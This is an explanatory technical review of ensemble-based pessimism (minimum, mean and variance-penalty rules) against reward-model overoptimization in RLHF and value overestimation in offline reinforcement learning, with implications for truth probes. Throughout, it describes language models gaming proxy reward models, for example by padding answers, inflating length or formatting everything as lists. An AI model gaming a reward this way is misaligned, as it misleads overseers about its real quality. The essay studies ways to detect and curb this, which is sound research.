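Coste and colleagues argue that optimizing the lowest score in an ensemble will not lead to overoptimization as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. With the mean, one member with a large enough error can still raise the score. Suppose a padded answer has a true quality of 2, and five reward models score it at 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12. A better answer has a true quality of 3, and all five score it at 3. Ranking by the mean puts the padded answer first, 4 to 3, while ranking by the minimum puts the better answer first, 3 to 2.

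Different members can meet this condition on different responses, so no single reward model has to be reliable on all of them. But the scores must be on the same scale as true quality, because otherwise "overestimate" has no meaning.

The condition also guarantees less than Coste and colleagues' wording suggests. If the lowest score never exceeds true quality, the chosen response is at least as good as its score, but true quality can still fall while the search raises the lowest score. For example, a search could move from a response with a true quality of 5 and a lowest score of 1 to one with a true quality of 3 and a lowest score of 2. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

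### The founding experiment

Coste and colleagues built on Gao and colleagues' method, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a public test bed of instructions and preference data. The language model being trained had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion.

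The language model wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model's scores determined which response counted as better. Human annotators agree only about 60–75% of the time, so in half of the experiments the researchers mislabelled 25% of the pairs to imitate this disagreement. They then trained five proxy reward models on the same pairs, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training data.

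In the best-of-n experiments, n went up to 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4. Of the three rules tested with the 44-million-parameter reward models (the minimum, the variance penalty and the mean), only the mean led to overoptimization, and only with noisy labels. All three improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result of optimizing the five reward models individually.

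The mean shared in these gains, so they are evidence for using an ensemble but little evidence for any particular rule. The researchers also counted how often each rule's final responses beat those from a single reward model, as scored by the gold model. For best-of-n with noisy labels, the win rates were 57.8% for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. Performance under the mean had passed its peak by then, but had fallen very little.

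The rules differed more under proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the language model in many small steps. After 3,000 steps against the smallest reward models, with noisy labels, the mean beat single reward models 50.8% of the time, the minimum 57.9% and the variance penalty 59.0%. After 6,000 steps against the largest reward models, the mean reached 56.2% and the variance penalty 63.1%. The standard deviations across the five single models were 3 to 4 points, so the advantage of the minimum and the variance penalty over the mean is probably real but not large.

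Neither cautious rule alone fully prevented overoptimization in PPO. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. With noisy labels, the mean did best at a coefficient of 0.1. The overoptimization that remained without a KL penalty implies that either all five members sometimes overestimated the same responses, or quality fell but stayed above the lowest score.

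The variance between the five members provides some evidence about the mechanism. With noisy labels, it grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when PPO optimized the mean, as one would expect if the language model were finding responses that only some members overrate. Under the variance penalty, it grew by about 20%, but this smaller increase is less informative than it looks because the training directly rewarded low variance. The researchers did not report the change in variance when PPO optimized the minimum.

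Another finding supports combining reward models instead of choosing one. The 44-million-parameter models had slightly different losses on held-out comparisons, but these differences did not predict which models would lead to overoptimization. The model with the worst loss did not, while some with better losses did. A developer who picked the model that did best on familiar data could therefore have picked a more exploitable one. Someone choosing between truth probes that fit the labels equally well has the same difficulty.

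The results held up when the researchers raised the label noise to 35% or extended PPO to 10,000 steps. Adding a fourth ensemble member improved performance noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little.

### How far the experiment reaches

All the models were small, and all the instructions came from one dataset. Coste and colleagues call for replication with larger language models and other data. The gold model both labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so the experiment measures how well an ensemble recovers the preferences of one 7-billion-parameter network, and it counts that network's errors as correct.

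A language model can avoid overoptimizing a preference score and still write falsehoods. One example from the paper shows this, though a single example proves little else. Asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, the model trained with PPO on a single reward model named the right one, then repeated at length that it was a major hub. The model trained on the minimum gave a more readable answer but placed the airport about 43 miles away. The model trained on the variance penalty placed it about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south of downtown.

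The label noise is also milder than the errors that worry people who build truth probes. Mislabelling a quarter of the pairs simulates disagreement between annotators, not a misconception that most of them share.

### The minimum as an extreme penalty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all versions of a single formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight toward the lowest-scoring members of the ensemble but pays a price for doing so. The price is β times the KL divergence between the new weights and equal weights. The lowest total the adversary can achieve is

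−β × log[(e^(−s₁/β) + … + e^(−s_N/β)) / N]

When β is very large, the penalty keeps the weights nearly equal, and the result approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest member, and the result approaches the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

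The five invented probe scores for statement A from the first section (0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20) show where the normal approximation breaks down:

| β | Full formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | −3.21 |

The full formula approaches the lowest score, 0.20, but never goes below it. The variance penalty keeps falling below 0.20, to values that no weighted average of the five probes could produce. A heavy variance penalty can therefore be more pessimistic than the minimum, though people usually consider it milder.

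Hahami and colleagues consider the minimum appropriate when a reward model could be arbitrarily wrong, but they cite Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike. They default to the variance penalty because little can be inferred from a few scores about the rest of the distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

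The normal approximation is doubtful for truth probes. If some probes track truth and others track common belief, their scores for a popular misconception will form two clusters, which the mean and variance do not show.

The theory also links λ to the KL penalty in a way that doesn't match practice. If the same β sets both, a KL coefficient of 0.01 implies λ = 50, but Coste and colleagues got good results with λ = 0.5. Hahami and colleagues allow the two coefficients to differ, though they ran no experiments to find out how.

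### Cheaper ensembles and cheaper penalties

Later researchers looked for ways to estimate uncertainty without using several full reward models. Most tested penalties rather than the minimum.

One way to train fewer parameters is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a large weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction BA, so that the layer uses W + BA. B and A are thin matrices with few entries. The members of an ensemble can share W and each have their own B and A. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, built five-member ensembles this way, training 4.53% of the parameters of a 350-million-parameter model and 1.25% of those of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

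Members that share so much tend to agree even when they are wrong. Zhai and colleagues therefore stacked the members' A matrices and added a term to the training loss that favors a large nuclear norm (the sum of the stack's singular values). If the members were copies, the stack would have no higher rank than one of them, so the term pushes them apart. Disagreement rose gradually with this term as the language model moved away from its starting point, whereas without it disagreement rose quickly and then no longer distinguished good responses from those of overoptimized models. Accuracy on held-out comparisons also improved for Llama 2, from 68.5% for a single fully trained reward model to 71.0% for a plain LoRA ensemble and 72.0% for the diverse one.

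During reinforcement learning, the method subtracts a multiple of (u − ū) from the average reward, where u is the standard deviation of the members' scores for a response and ū is its average over earlier responses. A response on which the members agree more than usual therefore gets a small bonus. On a summarization task, optimizing only the mean of the diverse ensemble still led to significant overoptimization, as measured by a 6-billion-parameter gold model. Adding the penalty eliminated it. After the results of Coste and colleagues, this is the clearest support for doing more than averaging. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may keep the language model from producing good responses that differ slightly from the training data.

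Their result doesn't apply to the minimum. The training loss depends on the average of the five members' scores, so no single member has to be a good reward model. The argument for the minimum holds only if, for each response, at least one member's score is not too high, and training on the average doesn't optimize for that.

In some ensembles, the members share everything except a final linear layer, much as truth probes are separate linear readings of the same activations. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of this kind. If the same holds for probes, an ensemble trained on one layer of one model may provide less protection than the reward-model results suggest.

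*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* does without an ensemble. Its uncertainty estimate uses e, the vector of activations in the reward model's last layer for a given prompt and response:

U = b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

The matrix M is the sum of the products eeᵀ over all the training responses, plus a small constant on the diagonal, and b sets the scale. U is small when e points in directions that the training data cover well, and large when it doesn't. A developer can compute M⁻¹ once and reuse it, so the estimate adds little computation.

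The researchers compared U with the disagreement between three 3-billion-parameter reward models, together roughly as large as the single 7-billion-parameter model that U came from. U tracked the gap between proxy and gold scores more closely, especially on summarization, even when the ensemble had five models. When each estimate was used as a penalty on individual responses, judges (GPT-4 and human labellers) preferred summaries from the model trained with U 64% of the time and those from the model trained with the ensemble of smaller models 26% of the time. On a dialogue task, the figures were 39.5% and 31%. With a fixed budget, one large scorer with a good uncertainty estimate may be better than several small ones. The formula for U would also work on the activations that a truth probe reads.

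A related approach penalizes responses according to their distance from familiar data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this to best-of-n. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to reinforcement learning, partly because ensemble penalties also lower the scores of familiar responses.

### One pessimistic scorer for all responses

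The minimum can come from a different ensemble member for each response, which may make it too pessimistic. Suppose scorer P gives two responses 0.2 and 0.9, and scorer Q gives them 0.9 and 0.2. The minimum is 0.2 for both, so a language model that produces each half the time gets an average of 0.2. But if either scorer is right about both responses, the true average is 0.55. In general, the lowest average under any single scorer is at least as high as the average of the lowest scores.

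AdvPO, the training method in the lightweight-uncertainty paper, uses the less pessimistic version. It considers all the reward models whose final layer lies within a confidence region around the trained model's, finds the one that gives the language model's responses the lowest average reward relative to a set of reference responses, and trains the language model to score well under it. Judges preferred its summaries to those of ordinary PPO by 75% to 18%, and to those from a penalty on individual responses by 67% to 30%. But much of the gain came from the reference responses. AdvPO without them lost to the full version 74% to 17%, while ordinary PPO with them lost to it only 55% to 39%.

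Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into the reward model before the language model is trained on it. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps:

1. For each prompt, sample 64 responses and keep the one that the reward model scores highest.
2. Adjust the reward model to lower that response's score relative to a reference response, while still fitting the human preference data.

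The method mostly lowers scores that the data do not support, because lowering a supported score makes the fit worse. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the reward model can represent the true reward, best-of-n selection with the resulting model does about as well as with any other reward model whose selections the data cover.

They tested PET on summarization with 1-billion-parameter models, using a larger language model to compare the summaries with human-written ones. With best-of-64 selection, the summaries won 39.2% of comparisons using the pessimistic reward model and 32.0% using the ordinary one. The gap was much larger under PPO with no KL penalty, where the win rates were 40.8% and 7.2%. The ordinary model's collapse is typical of overoptimization.

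Ordinary PPO with a KL penalty reached 40.2%, though, so on this task pessimism could replace the KL penalty but did not clearly improve on it. Combining the two gave only 36.0%, which suggests that using both can be too cautious. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the method scored 98.3%, against 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0% for the best alternative. The model that labelled the training data for this second task also scored the results, so the score was the true objective by construction.

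Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) write in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* that explicit ensembles have had "only modest success in standard settings". They take the worst case over all preference models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. A preference model estimates the probability that people prefer one response to another. Their main method, P3O, trains the language model to win such comparisons against a mixture of its own earlier versions. It also trains the preference model to lower the language model's win rate without moving far from the best fit. A variant called PRPO does the same with a reward model.

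On summarization, a Gemini model preferred P3O's outputs to those of three standard methods 63–66% of the time, and PRPO's 58–60% of the time. On a helpfulness task with 8-billion-parameter models, the results were mixed:

| Opponent (no pessimism) | P3O wins | PRPO wins |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69% | 62% |
| REINFORCE | 54% | 46% |
| Nash-EMA | 33% | 24% |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preference data without a separate reward model, REINFORCE is a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, and Nash-EMA resembles P3O without the pessimism. Nash-EMA did well partly because the judge favored longer responses. Its responses and REINFORCE's were 40–50% longer than those of the pessimistic methods, and REINFORCE formatted nearly all its answers as lists. When Gupta and colleagues asked the judge to favor responses that were both helpful and concise, the pessimistic methods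 did much better against Nash-EMA.

On summarization, REINFORCE inflated the length of its outputs while staying closer to the starting model than P3O or PRPO did. The policy that Xu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty reached a KL divergence of 114 from the starting model and still wrote good summaries. So distance from the starting model is a poor guide to how much a language model is exploiting its scorer, which is a reason to prefer penalties based on the scorer's uncertainty.

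Gupta and colleagues also found a case in which pessimism backfires. Suppose the data show that people always prefer y₁ to y₂ but contain no comparisons with a third response, y₃. A policy that assumes the worst about every comparison has to allow for y₃ beating y₁ and for y₁ beating y₃. Its safest choice is to produce y₃ half the time, even though nothing is known about y₃. This happens because a low estimate of p(y₁, y₃) is a high estimate of p(y₃, y₁), just as a low truth score for a statement is a high one for its negation. Gupta and colleagues solve the problem by restricting the imagined opponent to responses that the data cover well.

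### Later work with the minimum itself

None of these methods reports the lowest score of a few separately trained models, but two later papers return to that rule. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies it to DPO, in which the language model's own probabilities define a reward, β log(π/π₀). The method trains several models and subtracts from each one's implied reward a term based on responses to the same prompt from outside that model's share of the data. This puts the rewards on a common baseline so that they can be compared, and the method then takes the lowest one for each response.

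Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, examine whether ensembles still help when developers keep collecting new preferences, a question Coste and colleagues left open. They ran four rounds of training. In each round, the current language model produced new responses, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model. They then optimized the language model against the latest reward model, the mean of all the reward models so far, their minimum, or a single model made by averaging their weights. Each reward model learned from responses written at a different stage of training, so the ensemble's members differ in more than their random seeds.

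Overoptimization generally decreased from round to round, but a small amount remained after the fourth, however the researchers combined the reward models. Training on the preference data from all rounds together made a large difference to the gold score. A comparable step for truth probes would be to label the statements on which the probes disagree, where people can do so, and retrain the probes.

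## The case for pessimism from value ensembles in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning provides the most dramatic results in favor of the minimum rule. On 18 standard robot-control tasks, a method that used the lower of two Q-functions averaged 16 points on a scale where 100 is expert performance. An and colleagues raised the average to 84 by using the lowest of 10 to 500 Q-functions. The rule works there by stopping errors that grow with every round of updates. Fitting a truth probe involves no such rounds, so the mechanism matters more than the scores in deciding what carries over to probes.

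### How noise becomes overestimation

As the first section explained, Q-learning takes the maximum over estimated action values, which favors upward errors. This bias grows with the number of actions. Suppose a state offers three actions that are all worth 5, and a Q-function estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the three is 5.85 on average. With ten such actions, the largest would be 6.54 on average.

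Q-learning then puts this inflated value into the target for the previous state, r + γ × (largest value). If one maximum adds a bias of b, here 0.85, and the next state's estimates are already too high by e, the new estimate is too high by γ(e + b). With γ = 0.9 and e starting at 0, the bias is 0.76, 1.45 and 2.06 after the first three updates, and it levels off at γb/(1 − γ), or 7.6. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, it levels off at about 84. The example exaggerates the problem, because the errors are new at every update and no action is clearly better than the others.

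Robots usually choose from a continuous range of actions, so most methods for controlling them do not compute a maximum. They train a policy network, called the actor, to produce actions that a Q-function, called the critic, scores highly. The actor still ends up at the actions that the critic overestimates. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that overestimation and the build-up of errors persist in this setting. Their remedy, clipped double Q-learning, trains two critics on the lower of their two values:

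y = r + γ × min{Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)}

Here a′ is the action that the actor chooses in the next state s′. In the three-action example, using the lower of two independent estimates for each action cuts the bias of the maximum from 0.85 to 0.13. Using the lowest of three makes it −0.22, so the values are too low. The number of Q-functions therefore controls how much the values are overestimated or underestimated.

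Two Q-functions are too few when the agent can't collect new data. Soft actor-critic (SAC) already uses the lower of two Q-value estimates, and it averaged 16 points, while imitating the actions in the dataset averaged 50.

### What a lower bound guarantees

Jin, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, gave a precise justification for penalizing uncertain actions. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, restate it and build on it. The theory requires a penalty Γ(s, a) that covers the error. With probability at least 1 − ξ, where ξ is small, the following must hold for every state and action at once:

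|update estimated from the data − true update| ≤ Γ(s, a)

The argument is easiest to follow for a single decision. Let q(a) be the true value of action a, and q̂(a) its estimate.

1. The error is at most Γ(a), so q̂(a) − Γ(a) is never above q(a). It is a lower confidence bound.
2. The agent picks the action â with the highest lower bound. Its true value is at least that bound, which in turn is at least the bound for the best action a*, so q(â) ≥ q̂(a*) − Γ(a*).
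3. The estimate for a* is too low by at most Γ(a*), so q(â) ≥ q(a*) − 2Γ(a*).

The agent's loss therefore depends only on how uncertain the best action is. The guarantee is just as strong when the data contain almost no information about the other actions. For a sequence of decisions, the loss is at most a constant times the sum of the penalties along the path the best policy would take, so a dataset that covers good behavior well is enough, even if it covers little else.

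Pessimism can fail if the penalty is too small, because the penalized estimate may still exceed the true value. Suppose a familiar action has a true value of 7, an estimate of 7 and a penalty of 0.5, while an unfamiliar one has a true value of 3, an estimate of 9 and a penalty of 1. The penalized estimates are 6.5 and 8, so the agent picks the unfamiliar action even though it is worse.

With finitely many states and actions, the penalty is β/√(n + λ), where n is the number of times the data contain the action in that state, λ is a small constant, and β sets the penalty's strength. Bai and colleagues show that, if values are linear in known features and the noise is normal, the standard deviation across an ensemble estimates the corresponding penalty up to the factor β. This result gives ensemble disagreement a theoretical basis only under those assumptions.

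With neural networks, Bai and colleagues found that penalizing uncertainty in the targets for the dataset's own actions did not control the values of unfamiliar actions, so they also had to sample unfamiliar actions during training and push their values down. Their theorem requires the true updated values of those actions, which are unknown, so they used the current estimate minus a penalty. They also tuned the strength of this penalty, reducing it from 5 standard deviations to 0.2. The method, PBRL, averaged 74.4 on 15 tasks, against 67.6 for the best existing method they tested. These scores show that the penalty is useful, but not that it is at least as large as the error in the value estimates.

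Only the first step of the argument applies to someone who reads a probe's score without choosing between options. If the penalty is at least as large as the probe's error, the score minus the penalty is a valid lower bound. The second and third steps explain why pessimism leads to good decisions, so they don't apply to a report on one statement.

### From two Q-functions to five hundred

An and colleagues tested how well taking the minimum works without other safeguards. Their method, SAC-N, is SAC with N Q-functions instead of two. All N learn from the same target, which uses the lowest of the N value estimates, and the actor learns to choose actions whose lowest estimate is high.

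The tasks came from D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets. They involved three simulated robots with six datasets each, and a score of 0 means acting at random. The comparison included conservative Q-learning (CQL), the leading method at the time, which lowers the values of actions outside the dataset without estimating how uncertain each one is. The last column of the table shows a harder task, in which a robotic hand must align a pen using data from only 25 human demonstrations.

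| Method | Q-functions | Average of 18 tasks | Hopper robot, medium data | Pen, human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the data | none | 49.9 | 54.1 | 25.8 |
| SAC | 2 | 16.2 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| CQL | 2 | 73.7 | 61.9 | 35.2 |
| SAC-N | 10–500 | 84.5 | 100.3 | 9.5 |
| EDAC | 10–50 | 85.2 | 101.6 | 52.1 |

The most impressive result is on hopper, where SAC-N matched the expert after training on "medium" data from a policy about a third as good. Pessimism about individual actions did not limit the agent to copying the actions in its data. SAC-N and EDAC chose from a wider range of actions than CQL did, because they penalize an unfamiliar action only if the Q-functions disagree about it.

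On the pen task, which had about 5,000 recorded steps, using the lowest of 100 Q-functions did much worse than plain imitation. An and colleagues suggest that the small dataset partly explains this. Reporting the lowest of many truth probes may have a similar problem when there are few labeled statements.

A larger ensemble is more pessimistic because its lowest member lies further below the mean. In a normal distribution, about one draw in 6 lies more than one standard deviation below the mean, one in 44 more than two, and one in 741 more than three. An ensemble needs roughly that many members before its lowest is likely to be that far down. By the approximation in the first section, going from ten members to five hundred less than doubles the penalty.

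Measurements during training fit this account. The gap between the mean and the minimum was much larger for random actions than for actions in the dataset, and this difference increased with N. The gap also closely tracked the standard deviation.

An and colleagues chose N, the number of value networks, separately for each robot. They used 10 for one, 20 for most datasets of another, and 200 or 500 for the hopper. Their choice of N also set how pessimistic the method was, because it used the lowest of the N estimates. They could compare settings by running the resulting policies in a simulator. People who use truth probes on questions nobody can answer have no such test, so they can't tune the number of probes this way.

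### Making fewer Q-functions enough

The hopper needed hundreds of Q-functions because its ensemble members were too alike near the data. Suppose all of them give a dataset action the same value, and their values also change at the same rate as the action moves in some direction w. They will then agree about a nearby unfamiliar action in that direction, however wrong they are, and the minimum will barely penalize it. For a step of length k, the variance of their values is approximately

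k² × wᵀ Var(∇Q) w

where ∇Q is the gradient, which describes how a Q-function's value changes with the action. If the gradients are all the same along w, the variance is zero.

EDAC, short for ensemble-diversified actor-critic, adds a term to the training loss that penalizes similarity between the Q-functions' gradients at the dataset's actions. This reduced the ensemble for the hopper task from as many as 500 Q-functions to 50. With 50 Q-functions on the medium hopper data, the score was 7.3 without the term and 101.6 with it. But on data from a random policy, adding the term reduced the score from 25.3 to 6.7.

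A more obvious way to diversify the ensemble, rewarding variance in the Q-values themselves at the dataset's actions, failed when An and colleagues tried it on expert data for a walking robot. The best of three settings reached a return of 511, against 5,236 for EDAC. At the strongest setting, the standard deviation of the Q-values was 10.6 for dataset actions and 15.1 for random ones, so the penalty hardly distinguished the two. Under EDAC, the standard deviations were 1.2 and 10.5.

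This suggests measuring how much probes disagree on familiar statements whose truth is settled and on unfamiliar statements that some probes get wrong. A useful ensemble would agree on the first set and disagree on the second. If the probes disagree equally on both, taking the minimum mostly lowers every score. Training probes to have different directions does not guarantee a useful ensemble, because probes with very different directions can still classify statements the same way.

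Adding a minimum to a method that is already pessimistic can also make it perform worse. When An and colleagues increased the number of Q-functions in CQL from 2 to 100, CQL's score on the medium hopper data fell from 61.9 to 43.7.

### Separate targets or a shared one

SAC-N and EDAC use the minimum inside the training loop, so every Q-function learns from the same pessimistic target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, argue that this is a mistake. In their alternative, each Q-function learns from its own values, and pessimism enters only when the actor uses the finished estimates:

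independent target: yᵢ = r + γQᵢ(s′, a′)

shared target: y = r + γ × [mean of Qᵢ(s′, a′) − standard deviation of Qᵢ(s′, a′)]

In both cases, the final lower bound is the mean minus one standard deviation, but earlier lower bounds influenced the estimates in only one of them.

Their theorem covers infinitely wide neural networks that evaluate a fixed policy and differ only in their random starting weights. Let dᵢ be the part of network i's prediction that comes from those starting weights and that fitting the data does not remove. A matrix C describes how the targets at the recorded actions affect the predictions for the next states. Repeated updates multiply by γC again and again, which adds up to

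B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …

With independent targets, each network carries its own dᵢ through all the updates, so its estimate becomes B(CR + dᵢ), where R is the list of rewards. With a shared target, all the networks receive the same numbers, so at every update they differ only by dᵢ. Each update then subtracts the standard deviation of dᵢ, and the later updates multiply what was subtracted. Both lower bounds start from the average estimate BCR and subtract a penalty:

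independent penalty = standard deviation of (B dᵢ)

shared penalty = B × (standard deviation of dᵢ)

The independent penalty is a standard deviation, so it is never negative. The shared penalty can be, because B has a negative entry wherever raising the target at one point lowers a network's prediction at another. Suppose a state's row of B is (1, −0.9) and the two standard deviations are 0.5 and 1. The shared penalty is then 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and subtracting it raises the estimate by 0.4. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the independent penalty is √(0.5² + 0.9²), or about 1.03.

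To see whether this happens outside specially chosen cases, Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with linear Q-functions and small random datasets. After discarding the runs in which repeated updates might diverge, they found 221 in which the "lower bound" was above the average estimate for at least one state and action. They don't report how many runs remained, so we know only that at least 22% of them had this fault.

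The theorem covers the mean minus the standard deviation, so the case against shared minimums relies on experiments. It also shows only that the independent lower bound stays below the ensemble's average, so the bound can still be above the true value if all the networks overestimate an action by a similar amount.

Shared targets sometimes work. In another of their simulations, an agent moved steadily along a line with no data in the middle third. Independent training gave high uncertainty at states from which the agent would have to cross the gap, and little uncertainty beyond it. Both kinds of shared pessimistic target approximated the lower bound from independent training reasonably well.

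The clearest practical difference came from mazes. A simulated four-legged robot has to walk from one corner to the opposite one, and it gets a reward only near the goal. The data contain walks along other routes, so the agent has to join pieces of different walks. Ghasemipour and colleagues' method, Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG), was well ahead of the published scores for CQL and for implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids evaluating actions outside the dataset:

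| Maze and dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 Q-functions | MSG, 64 Q-functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Versions with a shared minimum or a shared lower bound failed completely on these mazes with either 4 or 64 Q-functions, although only two lines of code differed. Most of the MSG results also relied on an extra penalty similar to CQL's. The 72.6 result on the large "play" maze did not use this penalty, so pessimism from the ensemble was enough there.

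MSG subtracted four or eight standard deviations from the mean, far more than taking the minimum does. If the values were normally distributed, an ensemble would need about 19,000 members for its expected minimum to be four standard deviations below the mean. For probe scores between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, subtracting four standard deviations would reduce a mean of 0.9 to 0.5.

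Results on the simpler robot tasks are harder to reconcile. An and colleagues did very well with a shared minimum. Ghasemipour and colleagues report in their main text that a shared minimum over 4 Q-functions matched MSG, but in their appendix they describe it as much worse and no better than a single Q-function. With 64 Q-functions, the shared minimum's performance dropped significantly on 7 of 12 datasets. An and colleagues chose the ensemble size for each robot, which may explain part of the disagreement. They did not test the mazes. The case for separate targets is strong on tasks that require joining many steps and weaker elsewhere.

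Training 64 separate networks ran at 11% of the speed of training one, so Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three designs that need less compute because the networks share most of their weights. The batch ensemble, one of the three, worked fairly well on the simpler tasks, but on the mazes all three were unreliable and failed at most settings.

The members of a multi-head ensemble, one of the designs meant to save compute, share every layer except the last. Reward-model ensembles of this kind had already raised doubts about probes that all read the same layer, and the failure of the multi-head ensemble here adds to them. The comparison is imperfect because training a multi-head ensemble changes the shared layers, whereas fitting probes leaves the language model unchanged.

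### Minimum or mean when choosing an action

In PBRL, each of the ten Q-functions learns from its own value minus the penalty described above. Bai and colleagues varied only the final step, training the actor on the minimum, the mean or the maximum of the ten. On the two kinds of dataset they tested, the minimum did best and the maximum worst. The mean did reasonably well, but training with it could be unstable on data from a mixture of policies.

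This modestly supports using the minimum. The Q-functions were already pessimistic, and Bai and colleagues say this is why the actor needs no large penalty of its own. They suggest that the minimum mainly removes occasional overestimates caused by errors in fitting the networks.

*ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) also separates the two steps. It uses four critics, with their mean in the training targets and their minimum for improving the policy and choosing actions. Replacing the mean with the minimum in the targets reduced the average score on six tasks from 63.7 to 4.2. Tarasov and Katzschmann caution that their search also found competitive versions with minimum targets when other settings were different, so the drop is partly due to the system being tuned around the mean. The result supports keeping pessimism out of the repeated updates, but because the four critics share one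 target, it does not show whether members should be trained separately.

To act, the finished system samples 32 possible actions, adjusts each slightly to raise its lowest score across the four critics, and carries out the one whose lowest score is highest. This is close to best-of-n selection with the minimum rule. Without the adjustment, choosing among eight candidates scored 14.1% higher than using a single sample. That improvement comes from having more candidates and does not show that choosing by the minimum works better than choosing by the mean.

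### Where ensembles stand in current benchmarks

Small ensembles are still standard in offline reinforcement learning, but the strongest recent methods rely mainly on other safeguards. ReBRAC-v2 averaged 74.8 across ten task categories of OGBench, a newer benchmark, while the next-best method averaged 52.3. It also had the highest averages in its comparison on D4RL's mazes (90.2) and robotic-hand tasks (33.6). It guards against unfamiliar actions mainly through loss terms that keep the policy close to the dataset's actions. Removing some of those terms cut the average by 88%, while using two critics instead of four cut it by 4.7%.

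Other 2026 results also suggest that value ensembles are useful but secondary. In *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), removing the two-critic ensemble made two strong methods worse on two of three tasks. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from SAC-N and EDAC, but notes that SAC-N often needs a large ensemble to be stable.

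It is less certain that large ensembles have fallen behind. Tarasov and Katzschmann did not include SAC-N or EDAC in their comparison, and they considered only two or four critics to limit computation. MSG's average score on the six D4RL mazes is 83.6, below ReBRAC-v2's 90.2 but close to those of several methods published years later. This comparison is rough because the methods were tuned differently and may have used different versions of the datasets.

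*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) uses an ensemble in a way that may suit probes better than taking the minimum of raw scores. It subtracts each of two critics' scores for the dataset's action from the same critic's score for the policy's action, and uses the variance of the two differences as the uncertainty. If one critic scores everything 3 points higher than the other, the 3 points cancel and don't affect the variance. The equivalent for probes would be to subtract each probe's score for a reference statement from its score for the statement being tested, which would keep a probe that scores everything low from always determining the minimum.

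### Applying caution to probes only once

These experiments support fitting each probe separately and combining the scores only when reporting them. Probes fitted to human labels are already trained separately, since no probe's output affects another's training. That would change if someone labeled new statements with the ensemble's lowest scores, retrained every probe on those labels, and repeated the process. Each round would pass its errors and excess caution to the next, much as shared targets do. Labels from people, or from another source outside the ensemble, avoid this loop.

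MSG keeps the lower bound out of the targets that train its value functions, but its actor still uses the bound at every policy update. MSG is therefore a looser precedent for probe reports than "only once" suggests. A probe report is simpler because nothing learns from the reported score.

That simplicity also removes much of the reason for pessimism, because reading the scores for a single statement doesn't involve searching for a high score or making repeated updates. Even picking the highest-scoring of several statements would add the bias only once. We therefore can't use SAC-N's jump from 16 to 84 points to estimate how much taking the minimum would improve a truth report.

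## The case for averaging

When someone reads a probe's score without searching for a high one, the score may be as likely to be too low as too high. Averaging several scores lets these errors cancel, while taking the minimum keeps only one score. Most of an ensemble's benefit would then come from having several members, and taking the minimum would lose part of that benefit.

Suppose one response is better than another by 1 point, and five scorers each rate both responses with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A single scorer ranks the two responses in the wrong order about 24% of the time, the minimum of the five about 14% of the time, and the mean about 6%. The minimum does worse than the mean because its error varies more from one response to the next. It is also too low for both responses, but that doesn't affect their order. The minimum would need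 more than 50 scorers to vary as little as the mean of five.

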